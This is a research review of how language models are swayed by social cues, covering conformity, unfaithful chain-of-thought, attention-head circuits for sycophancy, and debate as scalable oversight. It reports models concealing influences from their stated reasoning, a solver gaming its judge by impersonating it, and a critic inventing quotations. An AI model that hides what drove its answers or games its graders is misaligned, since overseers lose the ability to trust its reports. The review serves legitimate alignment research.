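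Asking for confidence ratings also changed how much the source mattered. Presenting the persuader as its supervisor reduced GPT-4o-mini's resistance on general knowledge by 1.5 points without the ratings and by about 43 points with them. For Llama 3.3-70B on medical questions, the same cue reduced resistance by 10 points without the ratings and by 1 point with them. A confidence rating is only a number, so producing one may involve no extra reasoning about the message. If it does count as elaboration, these results contradict a general rule that elaboration weakens cues.

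### Knowledge as ability

People need knowledge as well as time to evaluate an argument. A model comparable to a knowledgeable listener is one that reliably answers the question unaided. Knowledge predicts resistance in models much more consistently than reasoning does. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that four model families were less likely to adopt a group's wrong answer when they were more confident in their own initial answer. Llama 3 8B also conformed less in subjects where it was more accurate (a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects). Hussain and Nielbo found a correlation of −0.92 across the same subjects when they averaged over their 23 models. They found no relationship between a model's size and its conformity.

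Some correct answers are lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct MMLU answers that a model had kept when a single peer disagreed. Four unanimous peers overturned 14.7% of these, compared with 73.4% of the other correct answers. The contrast is partly circular, because a model that resists one peer is more likely to resist four, but models still abandoned about a seventh of the more secure answers when the peers gave no argument.

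Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but their comparison exaggerates the difference. Compared with a mixed group of peers, a unanimously wrong group raised the yield rate from 15.6% to 62.9%, while a unanimously right group raised the correction rate only from 32.7% to 51.5%. In the mixed group, three of the six peers gave the right answer and the others each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. The questions the models got wrong were also harder for them.

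A fairer comparison uses only the questions the models initially got wrong. On these, they switched to their peers' unanimous answer in 56.8% of cases when it was wrong and 51.5% when it was right, so they were no more likely to follow their peers when the peers were right.

Willingness to think may protect people from a misleading AI more than knowledge does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), each standard deviation increase in need for cognition reduced the misleading AI's success by 3.9 points, while expertise in physics, logic or probability made no reliable difference. The models seem to show the opposite pattern, though the experiments are too different to compare directly.

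More reasoning can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, and may make the gap harder to notice. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a model that declined to answer a question after a little reasoning. With more reasoning, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between their reasoning models' confidence and the correctness of their answers (r = 0.07). Unjustified confidence may make a model resist good advice as well as bad.

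None of this shows that a lack of knowledge puts models on the peripheral route, because by Bayes' theorem an unsure model should defer more even if it processes every message in the same way. The two-route theory also predicts that S will be smaller on unfamiliar questions, but testing this requires arguments of different quality. The nearest evidence comes from another of Hussain and Nielbo's tests, in which wrong peers added a one-line reason. This raised conformity by 2.1 points on MMLU, 0.1 on GPQA and 3.2 on SimpleQA, with no clear relation to how much the models knew. When the peers instead said they were certain, conformity fell by 4 points on MMLU and 13 on SimpleQA. Zhu and colleagues' models had conformed more to confident peers, so it is unclear whether expressed confidence raises or lowers conformity.

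### The predicted interaction

The evidence that reasoning makes a model weigh the cue less is mixed. Reasoning reduced the professor's advantage in several of the models Feng and colleagues tested, but it increased the influence of social cues in Halimeh and colleagues' online grocery store.

The evidence that more reasoning raises S is weaker. In the workplace chats that Pradhan and Goley used, thinking did not help models tell valid statistics from impossible ones, and the models seldom used the extra text to check the numbers. The three Claude models always spotted the impossible confidence interval in a separate review, but they questioned it in their reasoning about the chat in only 15 to 29% of trials.

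Thinking did have an effect when argument quality meant only whether a claim came with evidence. In Qwen3 32B, it roughly doubled the advantage of a claim with a valid method and statistics over a bare claim, mainly by making bare claims less influential. The advantage grew slightly in two of the Claude models and shrank slightly in the third. So thinking can make a model respond more to the presence of evidence without making it better at judging that evidence.

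Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that S is most likely to rise in mathematics, where a model can check each step. If thinking doesn't increase the advantage of valid proofs over broken ones even there, the analogy with human elaboration will be hard to defend.

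## Do a model's stated reasons or its internal activity show what moved it?

A changed answer shows that a message had an effect, but not whether the recipient weighed the reasons in it. One way to find out is to have people write down everything that came to mind while they received the message. *Mapping Cognitive Structures and Processes Through Verbal Content* (Cacioppo et al., 1997) reviews this method, called the thought-listing technique. Researchers usually classify each thought as favourable or unfavourable and add up the results. If people took the central route, strong arguments should have produced mostly favourable thoughts and weak ones mostly objections.

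The technique depends on people knowing what influenced them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right. The shoppers attributed their choice to the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. *Counting Every Thought* (Huang and Hutchinson, 2008) found that indirect measures, such as asking people to recognise thoughts instead of listing them, can work better when people can't or won't report what they were thinking.

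A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while deciding on an answer, can leave out what influenced that answer. For example, a model may choose B because a professor recommended it, but write only about the chemistry. Unlike an explanation given after a choice, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model reads its own reasoning as it continues, but it may still omit the cue that steered the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what produced the answer. To test this, they change a cue, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the text mentions the cue.

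### Labels that judges follow but rarely mention

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on two models acting as judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges read 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, and chose the better one in each pair. A sentence in the prompt labelled each text as the work of a human, a language model or an unknown source, or gave its date as 1950 or 2025. One comparison also used the label "a human expert in the field". The researchers then swapped the two labels, left the texts unchanged, and calculated

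shift = P(first text chosen | labels A, B) − P(first text chosen | labels B, A)

For example, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62% of pairs when that answer was labelled "expert" and the other "unknown". With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer in 44%, a shift of 18 percentage points towards "expert".

| Shift towards the first label (points) | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
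|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Model over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The researchers ranked the sources from most to least favoured: expert, human, model and unknown. They inferred that experts rank above ordinary humans without comparing the two directly. With 100 pairs, any one of the smaller shifts could be due to chance, but all twelve comparisons among human, model and unknown sources agreed with the ranking. The shifts also understate how many verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

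None of the judges' written justifications mentioned a label. They explained every verdict by qualities such as clarity or completeness.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The table shows the results for stories and, in brackets, the share of justifications that mentioned the label.

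| Shift in points (label mentioned) | 2025 over 1950 | Human over model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

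Claude 3 Haiku had by far the strongest preference for stories dated 2025, but its justifications never mentioned the date. Judges mentioned some labels more often when they compared factual answers. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of those justifications and Qwen in 57%, although the other four judges never did. No judge mentioned the author label (human or model) in more than 2% of cases.

Models can also mention cues that have little or no effect on their verdicts. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen mentioned them in 46% of its justifications of factual answers, but swapping the labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Gemma mentioned them in 25%, and its verdicts did not shift. Someone relying on the written reasons would have overestimated the effect of ethnicity on these two judges and missed the effect of dates on Claude.

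The prompt may be part of the reason explanations left out the label. It asked the judge to choose first and then briefly explain why that response was better. A judge that answered in that order gave its reason after choosing, so its explanation was closer to the shopper's than to a chain of thought. The wording also invited comments on the text rather than its author. Still, an accurate explanation would have mentioned any label that affected the choice, whether or not the judge should have used it.

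Labels can also change an explanation without changing the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare summaries by language models with summaries by older software, under true labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels. Even when wrong labels left the verdict unchanged, the wording of the explanation often shifted to suit them. Judges were considerably less sensitive to labels when they had to write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and then score and rank the summaries without editing the notes. The notes can still be biased, though, if the judge sees the labels while writing them.

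### Hints that change a reasoning model's answer

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the best-known test of whether reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

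Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believed the answer was, say, C. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. The professor hint was influential in about a third of runs.

Claude Sonnet 4 then read the reasoning in all 10,276 influenced cases and judged whether it openly depended on the hint. By this standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Young also used a second method, which counted any tell-tale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to three other models.

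| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

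The two methods disagree most about the professor. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases Sonnet judged that their reasoning did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A chain of thought might mention the opinion, include a plan to check independently, and then reach the same wrong option. A search for the word "professor" would count that as disclosure. In Qwen3.5-27B, the model that Ni tested, Sonnet found acknowledgement of the professor in only 24.2% of cases.

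The results don't show that models have become more honest since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. Young also counted every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint. Some models would have switched anyway, and in those cases a faithful chain of thought should not include the hint as a reason.

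Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the prompt may be a simpler explanation. It asked the model to select one option, and a short reply to that request has no obvious place to mention what influenced the choice.

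Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same yes-or-no answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it with a different line of reasoning each time. Models trained to think at length were more faithful on such tests, but not entirely.

Models without that training seem to disclose less. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, examined 109 chains of thought in which Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 models had switched to a wrong answer the user suggested. A keyword search flagged two as possibly mentioning the suggestion, but the researchers read both and found that neither did.

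### Looking for the cue inside the model

Since the written reasons are unreliable, Gupta and colleagues looked for the effect of cues in the model's internal activity. They define a cue as text that points to one answer without giving real evidence for it, and they used four main kinds:

- a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a made-up earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
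- an example containing the same question with a wrong answer

They call it a flip when a model answers correctly without the cue and gives the cued wrong answer with it.

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which copy information from one part of the text to another, for instance from a cue such as "the answer is B" to the point where the model is about to answer. Activation patching tests whether a particular head contributes to the cue's effect. The experimenter runs the question without the cue and records the head's output at the last position in the prompt. They then run the question with the cue, replace the head's output at that position with the recorded one, and let the rest of the model continue. If the correct answer returns, the head was contributing to the effect.

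Gupta and colleagues first patched attention heads one at a time to find the most influential ones, then patched the top eight together, mostly on flips they had not used for the selection. Patching these eight reversed 92% of flips in Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B, pooled over the four kinds of cue. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The effect was highly concentrated in Llama, which has about a thousand heads, and more spread out in Qwen 2.5 14B, where the top eight reversed 44% of flips.

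The four kinds of cue also shared most of these heads. In the two models tested, heads selected using only three kinds of cue still reversed 60 to 98% of the flips caused by the fourth. This would not have happened if each bias had a separate mechanism.

Some of the cues had very little credibility. In one, a user told Gemma 2 2B "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" before naming an option. The model chose that option on 71% of questions, compared with 14% without the cue. Mentioning an answer was enough to sway the model, as it was with the dog in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

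#### Did training put it there?

A common explanation of sycophancy is that human raters prefer agreement and post-training teaches models to provide it. Gupta and colleagues found that the relevant attention heads were already present after pretraining. They copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for these heads into a post-trained model, which then followed cues about as often as before. Query weights help determine which tokens a head attends to, and output weights help determine what it passes on, so post-training had apparently not built cue-following into these weights, though it may have changed other parts of the model.

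Pretrained models often followed cues in plain text. They can seem immune in a chat format because they rarely answer correctly there, which leaves few correct answers to lose. Llama 3.1 8B lost 75% of its correct answers to cues before post-training and 58% afterwards. Post-training significantly reduced the rate in four of the six models, although OLMo-2 7B may have become more susceptible. Training the pretrained Llama on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering questions, with no cues in them, made it follow cues in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Developers can therefore produce this behaviour without rewarding agreement.

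The last stage of training strengthened the effect of cues. Gupta and colleagues compared versions of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify. In 12 of 13 comparisons, cues raised the probability of the wrong answer more after this stage than before it, and 11 of these increases were statistically reliable. The increase was between 4 and 12 percentage points in the two smallest models and smaller in most tests on larger ones. The exception was Tulu-3 70B, which showed no change, but the final stage had barely altered its weights.

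To trace the increase in two models, the researchers swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between each model's earlier and later versions. These patterns determine which parts of the prompt each attention head draws information from. When the cue was a user's opinion, the swap moved each version 61 to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility. Swapping patterns in random sets of layers outside the circuit had much less effect.

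#### How far the result extends

Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions, and the search for heads covered models of at most 14 billion parameters. When models answered in their own words, patching the circuit had only a modest effect, reversing 15.6% of flips in Gemma 2 2B and 7.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, patching the best of five random sets of heads reversed 5.4%. The heads may therefore matter mainly for choosing among listed options.

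The patching tests also measured the model's answer at the end of the prompt, before it could write any reasoning. When Tulu-3 8B reasoned first, the rate at which it followed cues fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic problems, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. If a cue still affects the answer after reasoning, it may act through the words the model has written as well as through these heads.

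### Is this a peripheral route?

Cues without evidence share a mechanism in these models. A peripheral route would also require arguments to work through a different mechanism, and Gupta and colleagues did not compare cues with good arguments. Patching results are also easy to overinterpret. If an attention head only passes along the answer the model has already chosen, restoring the head's earlier output will restore the earlier answer, whatever caused the change.

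Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, provide evidence that some of these heads do that. They showed four models short passages that argued for a wrong answer by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. A few heads accounted for most of the effect. These heads copied whichever option they attended to and did not appear to evaluate anything. The passage changed which option they attended to. In Llama 3 8B, restoring only the main head's attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output. This head is in the same position as one of the strongest heads that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama 3.1.

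Sun and colleagues then tested whether the same heads respond to real evidence. For each question, they used a short text that made "cannot be determined" the right answer and a longer version that settled the question. They took one head's output from the run with the longer text and inserted it into the run with the shorter one. In Llama, inserting the main persuasion head's output alone produced the answer that the evidence supported in 44.6% of cases, more than for any other head. The figure was 47.4% in Gemma 3 12B and 40.4% in OLMo-2 7B, but only 6% in Qwen3 4B. Misleading passages and relevant facts therefore affect the answer partly through the same heads, which is evidence against two routes that stay separate until the answer.

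They could still be separate earlier on. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a way to distinguish heads that register an opinion from heads that deliver an answer. In one version of a question, the user endorsed a wrong option. In the other, nobody gave an opinion, but the researchers swapped the letters of two options, so the correct answer had a new letter. Heads that deliver an answer should matter in both versions, while heads that register an opinion should matter only in the first.

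Chen and colleagues found both kinds in Llama 3.1 8B. Around layer 12, the opinion began to affect the position where the model answers, before the model started to retrieve its own answer at layer 17. Switching off a few of the early opinion heads removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. The effect was more spread out in the other two models they studied.

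Most of the same opinion heads also mattered when questions had no listed options. This is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' weak result for free-form answers, because the same heads can rank highest in both settings but account for much less of the total effect when answers are free-form.

When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing another answer, a different set of heads suppressed the model's original choice. Kumar and Chopra found separate directions for sources and users, which also suggests that models register influence in several ways. But these findings don't show that models handle arguments differently from cues.

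Other results are hard to explain as careful weighing of evidence. Sun and colleagues replaced the name of the wrong answer in their passages with a description, so that "Herodotus" became "the Father of History". The case for the wrong answer was otherwise almost unchanged, but Llama gave up 34% of its correct answers instead of 47%, and Qwen gave up 27% instead of 54%. Part of the original effect apparently came from repeating a name that also appeared among the options, although the descriptions may have made some passages harder to follow.

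The effect of confidence also differed somewhat from what Bayes' theorem would suggest. Gupta and colleagues found that models followed cues somewhat more often on questions where they had been less confident, as a reasonable recipient would. But raising a model's confidence by changing its internal activity made it less likely to follow cues in only 7 of 13 settings and more likely in the other 6. The intervention may have raised the measured probability of an answer without changing whatever determines how much the model relies on a cue.

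A more direct test would remove the early opinion heads and then measure A, the effect of the source, and S, the effect of argument quality. If A fell and S did not, cues would act through at least one pathway that arguments do not need. If both fell, the heads probably respond to any recommendation, supported or not. The experimenter would also have to repeat the test with more and less reasoning. Kruglanski and Thompson could still reply that the model may process a speaker's name and reasons in separate heads but then use both as evidence in the same way.

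## Does debate let the better argument win?

A judge who hears only one side has to find the flaws in its argument without help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding an opponent who has a reason to point them out. The aim was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to evaluate directly.

In the proposed game, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and a developer would train a system by having it play against itself and rewarding the winner. The trained system could then answer questions without holding a debate, because its opening answer should be the one that would win.

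The proposal depends on the premise that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the objections that each debater thought most likely to win, not everything relevant to the choice.

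The same method can settle questions that a judge could not work through alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and counts again, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice was right at the start, Bob cannot win. With perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks could decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

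All of this depends on the judge checking the last number. If the judge instead believed whichever debater sounded more certain about it, the previous 20 rounds would be worthless.

The first experiment tested debate without peripheral cues. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two programs each claimed a different digit, one of them correctly, and took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. The debaters could not lie about a pixel and had no titles or tone of voice to use, so the result shows that competition can bring out useful evidence, but not that it protects a judge from peripheral cues.

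### When cues cancel

A small model shows how cues could decide a debate. Let p be the probability that the honest side wins, q its lead in argument quality, and c its lead in cues such as confidence or polish. The simplest assumption is that the two leads add up:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = q + c

With a quality lead of 1 and no difference in cues, the honest side wins 73% of the time. If the dishonest side has a cue lead of 2, the log-odds become 1 − 2 = −1, and the honest side wins 27% of the time with the same arguments. A successful refutation increases the quality lead, but the honest side will still usually lose if the cues affect the judge more.

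Defenders of debate can reply that equally skilled debaters will match each other's cues. Irving and colleagues wanted both sides to be equally capable, which a developer can arrange by using one model for both. If confident wording wins votes, both sides will learn to sound confident, c will return to zero, and the honest side will again win 73% of the time.

Nothing similar happens in consultancy, the usual comparison method, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge accepts or rejects that answer. Suppose a good argument for a right answer adds 0.5 to the log-odds of acceptance, a poor argument for a wrong answer subtracts 0.5, and the consultant's polish adds 2 in either case. The judge then accepts 92% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones. If the consultant defends right and wrong answers equally often, the judge is right 55% of the time. In a debate between the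 same two arguments, equally polished, the judge is right 73% of the time.

But cues cancel only if both debaters are able and willing to use them, and a debater that invents quotations to match a dishonest opponent is no longer honest. Some advantages also come from a debater's position in the game. One debater has to speak last, for example, and one may be defending the answer the judge already believes.

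Cues can lower the honest side's win rate even when they are equal on average. If each side is ahead by 2 on cues in half of the debates, the honest side wins 95% of the debates where it is ahead and 27% of the rest. Its overall win rate is then 61%, compared with 73% when cues are equal in every debate.

Matching cues keeps them from favouring the wrong side, but they can still distract the judge from the arguments. Suppose both sides use so much technical language that the judge can barely follow, and a quality lead of 1 counts for only 0.2. The honest side then wins 55% of the time, even though c is zero.

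Sometimes the honest debater can't show that its argument is better. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that its opponent can't efficiently refute. For instance, the opponent may know that a long proof reaches a false conclusion but be unable to find the faulty step. Even a judge who ignored peripheral cues such as authority and confidence could then decide wrongly.

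Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe two experiments from 2024 that set the pattern for later work. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Debate helped judges more than consultancy did, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which the judge could see the whole problem. On those tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked rather than exposing bad reasoning.

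### Cues that only one side has

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when only one side of a debate uses a rhetorical technique. Language models debated four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had found most suspicious. The judges were people who had not read the story and earned a bonus for naming the right suspect.

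Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones. In the altered debates, one side's arguments contained logical fallacies, used jargon, were longer, or relied on the judge's attachment to what the judge had read first (anchoring). The altered arguments sometimes came from the side accusing the culprit and sometimes from the other side.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant on its own. A shift of 8.6 points from an even split is about 0.35 in log-odds. In the model above, the honest side would still usually win, but a disadvantage of that size would lower its chance from 73% to 66%.

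The average effect of such techniques is probably smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if at least one of six model judges changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed away from it. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so they differed in content as well as length.

A bigger limitation is that the opponent never answered the altered arguments, because the researchers rewrote one side's turns and kept the other side's from the plain debate. An opponent who saw the altered arguments could have pointed out the fallacy or used the same jargon. The result is therefore evidence about unanswered cues and doesn't show whether debate neutralises them. To test that, an experimenter could have the opponent write a new rebuttal, with and without the same technique.

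Judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it less often than other judges (48% against 63%). But they identified that side after giving their verdict, and some may have called it biased because they had already rejected it.

Speaking order made a larger difference than the techniques. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so two stories may have been easier than the other two. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found the opposite preference in a model judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which favoured the second speaker in every pairing of debaters but one. The second speaker could respond to the first in every round and had the last word. Irving and colleagues had suggested having both sides speak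 at once, or holding each debate twice, once in each order.

#### What debaters learn in training

Using one model for both sides doesn't guarantee matched cues either. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Gemini model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and, as a critic, to argue that the solution was wrong. The judge was a weaker Gemini model that stayed fixed throughout. In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long text. The two players were equally skilled, but the bias was easier to exploit as the critic. A limit of up to 150 words on critiques restored the balance.

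With the limit in place, debate worked better than training the solver without a critic. The lone solver learned to write comments impersonating the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near that peak. Training on the known correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

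The trained critic often pointed out steps the solver had skipped. But when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and put its claims in capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made verdicts more accurate, even though the solver also began using capitals and accusations. The reply may have helped by correcting the critic or by matching its tone, and the experiment can't separate the two.

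Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic on the correct answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. Recognising a wrong argument evidently isn't enough to convince a judge that it is wrong.

### Checking a claim or taking someone's word for it

Elasky and colleagues examined how judges used the arguments. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, there was no critic. The proposer always defended its own solution, so consultancy was not at a disadvantage from consultants having to argue for answers they considered false.

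The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the participants said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
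|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the judge nearly always checked. In the other two, the judge checked less once there was a critic, even though the critic was meant to encourage scrutiny. As judge, GPT-OSS-20B apparently accepted the critic's opinion and reported it, much as a listener on the peripheral route accepts an expert's word.

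The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so even a judge that checked everything they said might have gained little. Because both conditions failed together, we can't tell from five pairings which mattered more. Giving GPT-OSS-20B a much better critic would help to separate them. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. A simpler prompt halved the gain in the first pairing to 7.3 points.

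In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. The critic therefore made judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, not just more likely to reject solutions. Nearly all of this benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. On these tasks, the long exchange that Irving and colleagues imagined was unnecessary. It may matter more for judges that can't check solutions themselves, such as the weakened judge in the mathematics experiment.

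### What the judge already believes

A judge's prior belief gives one side an advantage that neither debater created. In the model it adds a third term:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = q + c + b

Here b is how far the judge leans towards the honest side before the debate. If the debaters match each other's cues, b stays the same, so only better arguments can overcome a judge's false belief. Irving and colleagues listed this among their main worries.

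*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on questions about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or focused on exploratory research. Human judges chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of them started with a false general belief about the topic. The table also shows results for model judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

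| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people was statistically significant (p = .028), and the consultancy group did not improve (51.3% to 48.8%). But the debate group started below chance, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised its score to about 50%, which is more than half of the improvement it made. The percentages imply about 92 judges, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points. Debate probably corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the experiment doesn't establish that it made people reliable judges or that it beats consultancy by much.

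Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The title's contrast between people and models is hard to interpret because the proprietary models were already right about 85% of the time or more. They had few errors to correct and many more correct answers that a persuasive case for the wrong answer could overturn.

Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by giving models false beliefs through the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model that keeps the false belief may not be persuaded by the arguments, or may be following the prompt. A better test would use questions that the model gets wrong without being instructed to, just as many of the studies of wrong advice used questions that the model already got right.

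#### Arguing for one's own side

Models acting as debaters also have beliefs, in the sense that they consistently favour one answer. In the 2025 study, Carro and colleagues recorded the positions of four models on 145 contentious questions, mainly moral dilemmas, and had them argue both for and against those positions. All four were more persuasive when arguing for them. The researchers took this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

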